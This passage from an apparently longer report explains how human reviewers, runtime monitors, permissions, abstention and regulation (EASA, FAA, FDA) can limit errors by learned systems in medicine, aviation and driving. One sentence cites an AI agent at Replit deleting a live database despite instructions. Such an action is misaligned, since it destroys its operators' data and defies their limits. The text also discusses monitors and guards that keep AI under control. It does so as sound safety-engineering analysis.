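Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because fixing a defect itself takes time. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there had been a correct task in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the second figure is very uncertain.

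The participants worked in a laboratory on unfamiliar code, and most rated their own skill as intermediate. Professional programmers working on code they know might do better. But two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which should have made participants unusually suspicious.

People can't detect some errors by checking one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the program had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees an occasional alert can't work out those rates, so someone has to collect the results for many patients.

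The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling a machine that was right. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

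e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

w < ec / (1 − e)

For the first machine in the example above, with e = 5% and c = 80%, the reviewer can wrongly change up to 4.2% of correct outputs before review adds more errors than it removes. For the second, with e = 0.1% and c = 30%, the limit is 0.03%, or three correct outputs in 10,000. A reviewer who wrongly changed one in 200 would raise the final error rate to about 0.57%, more than five times the rate of the machine alone. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer caught were much more harmful than those the reviewer added.

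Some evidence suggests that people make too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through six difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with access scored lower than the model alone, but doctors in the NOHARM study left many of a model's good suggestions out of their plans.

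Some groups defer to machines more than others. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong AI recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall but followed it more when it was right.

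The strongest evidence for combining people with machines comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial measured the results of the whole process, not how often radiologists corrected the AI, but it suggests that experiments with many planted errors exaggerate the harm automation bias does in routine work, where the machine is usually right.

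### What helps

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's result. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a study of this arrangement in routine breast screening. The AI examined the images only after two radiologists had finished. If they had cleared a woman but the AI flagged her images as suspicious, another reader decided. The clinics found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled few extra women for further tests. The study supports using AI as a check after radiologists have read the images, but it did not compare this with showing them the AI's result first.

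Judging independently also takes as long as doing the work without a machine, and people may still defer to the machine afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then reconsidered their grades with AI. Some changed a grade because the AI drew their attention to something they had missed, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment.

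Planted test errors have better experimental support. Airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

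However, in another experiment, planting only one of the two letters did not help students find the other. So a hospital that plants wrong doses may get better at catching wrong doses but no better at catching errors that nobody thought to plant. Evidence from other studies is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

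Planted errors also make it possible to measure a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 21% and 39%. If only 0.1% of outputs contained real errors, the reviewer would have to check about 100,000 outputs to encounter 100 of them, and nobody would know how many the reviewer had missed.

Displaying the machine's confidence could direct reviewers to the cases that most need checking, but only if confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker was barely less confident when it was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. These figures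 measure how much checking a system needs, but not whether seeing its confidence improves people's judgement. Explanations have been a disappointing way to improve that judgement. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports a randomised study in which a biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations of its predictions did not help.

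Regular practice without the machine may preserve skill, but the evidence is weak. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the loss of skill is real. If it is, occasional practice may not be enough, because the Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced and their detection rate still fell.

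## Restricting and approving systems whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted

Reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, so engineers also restrict what the machine can do. They can limit the conditions in which it works and the actions it may take, let simpler software overrule it, or have it pass difficult cases to someone else. None of these methods requires predicting everything the machine will do, but each depends on something that can fail, such as a sensor or a sample of past cases.

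Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers can't yet understand how a learned system works internally well enough to show that it will almost never fail. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can check with conventional methods. The alternative is to gather evidence about the learned part itself through careful training and testing, and most designs need some of both approaches.

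### Operating domains and permissions

An operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which a regulator or company has approved a system to work. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Its engineers need training and test examples that cover those conditions. The car also needs a detector for any other conditions, so that it can avoid driving in them.

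Such a limit can remove a lot of risk while barely reducing the system's use. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of driving hours, and a car crashes once in a million hours in clear weather and 100 times as often in fog. Over a million hours, it would have an expected 0.99 crashes in clear weather and one in fog. If it is designed not to drive in fog, and its detector recognises fog 95% of the time, expected crashes fall from 1.99 to 1.04, and the car loses only about 1% of its driving time.

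The detector will also make mistakes, especially if it relies on a learned component to recognise fog. Fog can form during a journey, so the car needs a safe way to stop as well as a rule about when to set off.

A domain's definition covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A domain defined as "adult brain scans" would still include scans from a make of MRI scanner on which the model is less accurate. The National Academies also point out that roads and hospitals are open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even within the domain. Engineers can add a novelty detector, which compares each new object with the kinds the model has learned, but the model may have learned only the features it needed for its task. For example, a model trained to tell cars from lorries needs only their size and shape, so it might treat a burning car as an ordinary one.

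An operating domain is harder to define for an AI agent that reads emails and web pages, because these can contain almost anything. Engineers can instead limit what the agent may do. The limit has to be in separate software that blocks forbidden actions, because a model may not follow an instruction, as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database showed.

Permissions also need to cover combinations of actions. An agent that restocks a hospital pharmacy and may spend up to £500 per order could still waste £50,000 on a hundred orders, so it also needs a daily limit. Permissions cannot prevent harm from inaction, such as the agent not ordering a drug that is about to run out.

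### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a system while it runs and can stop or replace it. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally does the job. If the monitor detects a safety risk, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The monitor only has to determine whether the simple controller could still recover, so it doesn't need to assess how well the complex one is doing its job.

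Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is

speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 400 / 10 = 40 metres

If the monitor and brakes take up to 0.6 seconds to react, the car travels another 12 metres first. The monitor must therefore switch to emergency braking before a stationary obstacle is less than 52 metres away. The car will then stop in time even if the learned controller would have driven straight on. But on a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 92 metres, so a monitor set for a dry road will switch too late.

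With this design, engineers no longer have to prove that the learned controller is safe, but they do have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work. Suppose the learned controller creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours. The monitor misses one in 10,000 of these situations and raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. The fallback fails once in every 10,000 times it takes over, and the switch always works. The rates of dangerous failure per hour are:

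- Missed dangers: 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷
- Failed takeovers: (10⁻³ + 10⁻²) × 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶
- Total: 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

The system now fails about once in 830,000 hours instead of once in 1,000. Most of the remaining risk comes from false alarms, because they switch control to the fallback ten times as often as real dangers do.

To meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one danger in a million, and the fallback would have to fail in fewer than one takeover in 11 million. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor was good enough would take three million simulated dangers without a miss. Running these simulations is far more practical than three billion hours of driving, but the simulated dangers must resemble the ones the learned controller creates.

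The monitor also has to detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to build a monitor for a self-driving car without using AI to recognise other vehicles. If the monitor and the controller rely on the same camera software, neither will react to a pedestrian whom that software misses. They suggest using several layers, in which each monitor that uses AI is backed up by a simpler or different one, and the last layer is conventional. For instance, a radar that detects only that something is ahead could back up a camera that identifies what it is. The radar may raise more false alarms, since it can't tell a pedestrian from a drifting plastic sheet.

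A fallback must also be safe to use. A car can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A safeguard can itself cause harm, as the stall protection did on Qantas flight 72.

### Letting a system decline a case

A system abstains when it passes a case to a person or a fallback instead of answering or acting. This reduces errors if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong, but it leaves more work for others.

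A Danish study in *Radiology* measured this trade-off for chest X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues adapted a commercial AI to estimate how likely each of nearly 2,000 images was to show an abnormality. A hospital could let such a system report the images with the lowest estimates as normal and send the rest to a radiologist.

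The table shows what would happen at three cut-offs. The last three columns are calculations for 1,000 X-rays with the same mix as in the study, about 372 normal and 628 abnormal.

| Abnormal images the AI catches | Normal images it clears | Normal images cleared per 1,000 X-rays | Abnormal images wrongly cleared per 1,000 X-rays | Share of cleared images that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
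| 99.9% | 24.5% | 91 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 47.1% | 175 | 6 | 3.5% |
| 98% | 52.7% | 196 | 13 | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% would spare radiologists from reading 84 more normal images per 1,000, or about 15 for each additional abnormal image missed. Lowering it further to 98% would spare them only 21 more, or about three per additional miss. The second step would make sense only if most of the missed abnormalities were trivial.

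At sensitivities above 95.4%, the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists who originally reported the images. But the abnormalities it missed tended to be more serious than those the radiologists missed, perhaps because radiologists also consider the patient's history and earlier images. So to keep the harm the same, a hospital would have to set the AI to miss fewer abnormalities than radiologists do.

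The 99.9% figure is also uncertain. The study included roughly 1,200 abnormal images, so the figure represents about one miss, and the true miss rate could be as high as 0.4%.

A European certification body approved a product of this kind, Oxipit's ChestLink, in 2022. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) still treat it as an open question whether British hospitals can do without the radiologist.

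A car in traffic can't simply pass a difficult case to someone else. The National Academies suggest that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, to give itself time to gather more information, and move closer until it can.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a cut-off that keeps the average error rate below a chosen limit. Suppose a hospital wants a model's list of possible diagnoses to include the right one for at least 90% of patients. The hospital takes 999 past patients with known diagnoses, none of whom were in the model's training data, and records the probability the model gives to each patient's correct diagnosis.

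Suppose this probability is at least 12% for 900 of the 999 patients. For each new patient, the hospital lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 12%. If the new patient comes from the same population, they are equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the patients are ranked by this probability. The list therefore has at least a 90% chance of including the right diagnosis. This holds however bad the model is, although a worse model produces longer lists.

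A hospital might let the system answer only when the list has one entry, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose the system sorts 1,000 images into normal and abnormal, and lists both possibilities for 300 of them. Those 300 lists must include the right answer. If 90% of all the lists include the right answer, the 100 errors are all among the other 700 images, so about 14% of the answers the system gives are wrong.

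The guarantee can also fail for a subgroup. Suppose the lists include the right diagnosis for 94% of adults but only 54% of children. If nine patients in ten are adults, the average is 90%. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and children become half of all its patients, the average drops to 74%, even though the model hasn't changed.

The hospital could choose a separate cut-off for each group, which would restore the guarantee for children as long as new patients resemble past ones. But to include the right diagnosis 99.9% of the time without listing every possibility, it would need at least 999 past cases in each group. It would also have to know which groups matter, and a change in equipment or disease can make all its past cases a poor guide to new ones.

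### Europe's rules for learned systems in aviation

Aviation regulators are adapting some of these methods for machine-learning systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much it leaves to people.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Make decisions without dealing with the AI directly |
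| 1 | Provides information or advice | Make the decisions and carry them out |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitor it remotely, or take no part |

These levels describe how much authority the AI has, not how much harm it could do. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice can contribute to a crash. EASA therefore also considers how severe a failure could be when it decides how much evidence to require.

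In its March 2024 guidance, EASA proposed "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to learned models. Developers must show that their data are correct and represent the operating domain, that the model performs well enough on new data, and that it copes with all foreseeable conditions. They must also show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

EASA's guidance at first allows learned components only in less critical roles. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA would refuse any application with learned components at development assurance Level A or B, the levels for software that could cause a catastrophic or hazardous failure condition. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only Level D, for minor failure conditions. EASA explained that there was little operating experience and that nobody had yet worked out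 acceptable ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

Developers also need more help with the objectives that do apply. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about an aircraft's operation into evidence about the model. For example, if a landing system has to work "in light rain", someone must decide which images represent light rain and how many are enough.

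EASA's guidance is not yet binding. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI, which includes large language models, for later. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had yet to respond to public comments. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) said it would follow in 2026.

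In June 2026, EASA (2026) also proposed a new version of its guidance, which covers Level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the proposal, describes an idea called net safety benefit. If an AI system clearly made flying safer overall, EASA could reduce the assurance required of that system by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

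The idea makes sense for something like an extra warning system, which may prevent accidents even if it misses some dangers. But the benefit could shrink if pilots came to rely on the warnings and paid less attention.

EASA can approve individual products before the general rules are ready. According to its 2023 roadmap, it was already applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the framework would make it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. Such a system would only assist a person, so certifying it would not mean that EASA had accepted a neural network in control of an airliner.

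### Fixed and continually learning systems

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed while in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test a fixed model before it enters service. If they later retrain it on data from flights, they must assess the new version before installing it. A system that keeps learning in flight has no fixed version to assess, so its developers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic that may require new rules.

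The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed models, because they require a system to do its job and keep the risk from failures acceptable, whatever the technology. It considers the existing methods of showing compliance inadequate, partly because it is hard to trace a model's parameters to requirements. Engineers may also be unable to identify all the ways a model can go wrong, which makes it difficult to analyse the effects of its failures.

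The FAA therefore wants companies to gain experience in less critical uses first. It says Level D assurance may be appropriate for a small drone, even for systems that could cause a loss of control. In an airliner, losing control is catastrophic, so such systems require Level A.

Experience with drones may not transfer easily to airliners, and even a large drone programme would log far too few flight hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Early projects are more useful for finding unexpected kinds of failure and learning which checks catch them.

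The FAA notes that developers have already used machine learning to create the risk models in ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them whether to climb or descend. But ACAS X has a narrow task with few inputs, and it relies on tables of numbers computed in advance. It is therefore weak evidence that regulators could approve a large neural network that interprets camera images.

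Other work on approval is unfinished. According to *AI-based Tooling*, a June 2026 presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, a joint European and American industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of the year. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ran until September 2024, examined runtime monitors and other methods and concluded that safety-critical use would still require significant advances in assurance and certification.

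Road vehicles use learned components in more critical roles. Waymo's driverless taxis use them to recognise other road users, where mistakes can kill. The taxis work within a limited operating domain, which California narrowed by barring them from freeways.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This protects patients from bad updates but also delays good ones. For example, a company might put off retraining its software for a new kind of camera to avoid applying again.

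In 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve;
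- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that screens photographs of the eye, and plans to retrain it for two new cameras. The plan might require each new version to detect at least 87% of cases and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy people when tested on 2,000 photographs not used in training. It might also require separate results for each camera, so that good performance on one can't hide poor performance on the other. The company could then release the update to a few clinics first.

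Repeated attempts can weaken such a test. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the company independently tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

The plan also depends on the company foreseeing what could go wrong. The company can specify how it will test a new camera, but it can't write a test for a failure it hasn't imagined. It still has to monitor the software in use and may have to withdraw an update.

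The FAA expects each new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance, while the FDA can agree beforehand on how an update will be tested and let the manufacturer do the testing. The FDA's approach suits software whose errors a doctor or a later examination can catch. It would be harder to justify for flight controls, where a faulty update could cause a crash before anyone noticed the problem.

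### Can these methods justify a general-purpose model?

EASA and the FAA think they can extend existing assurance methods to learned components, starting with narrow tasks. A general-purpose language model is harder to assure because people can ask it almost anything. Its developers can't easily state an operating domain or show that their tests represent it.

The National Academies accept that engineers will use machine learning in safety-critical systems and describe how each stage of the engineering process would have to change. But they warn that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system must allow for its mistakes. They regard training data as an incomplete specification, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Formal verification does not yet scale to large neural networks, so engineers must rely on testing.

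Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing alone can ever provide enough assurance for a learned component in a critical role. But they think a system with good guards can be safe even if we know little about the AI inside it. Carmakers and others have long used similar methods for bought-in software whose origins they couldn't fully check.

But a guard needs a clear definition of what counts as dangerous. Engineers can define a collision, but not a good answer to every medical question. A guard could block a drug dose above a known limit or a drug the patient is allergic to. However, most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, which a guard that only blocks dangerous recommendations would miss. To detect that an important test was missing, a guard would have to determine what a good doctor would have ordered, so it might need to be as capable as the model it was checking.

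For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put more weight on resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them. This is reasonable for a customer service assistant whose mistakes a company can reverse, but it can't justify relying on a model where one mistake would be irreversible.

Supporters of general-purpose models can reply that evidence about the model still matters. If the model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses instead of once in 1,000, the same guard will miss one-hundredth as many mistakes. This is correct, but engineers can claim only as much improvement as their tests support. After 3,000 representative uses without a dangerous mistake, they can claim a rate of at most one in 1,000. If the job requires one in a billion, the guard can miss at most one in a million of the model's dangerous mistakes.

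The case for general-purpose models is much stronger when someone can check the output before using it. EASA told a conference in September 2026 that an AI tool may not need its own approval if people or other tools fully and independently verify what it produces. An engineer could therefore use a language model to write flight control software that then goes through the usual checks, and no regulator would have to trust the model to fly the aircraft.
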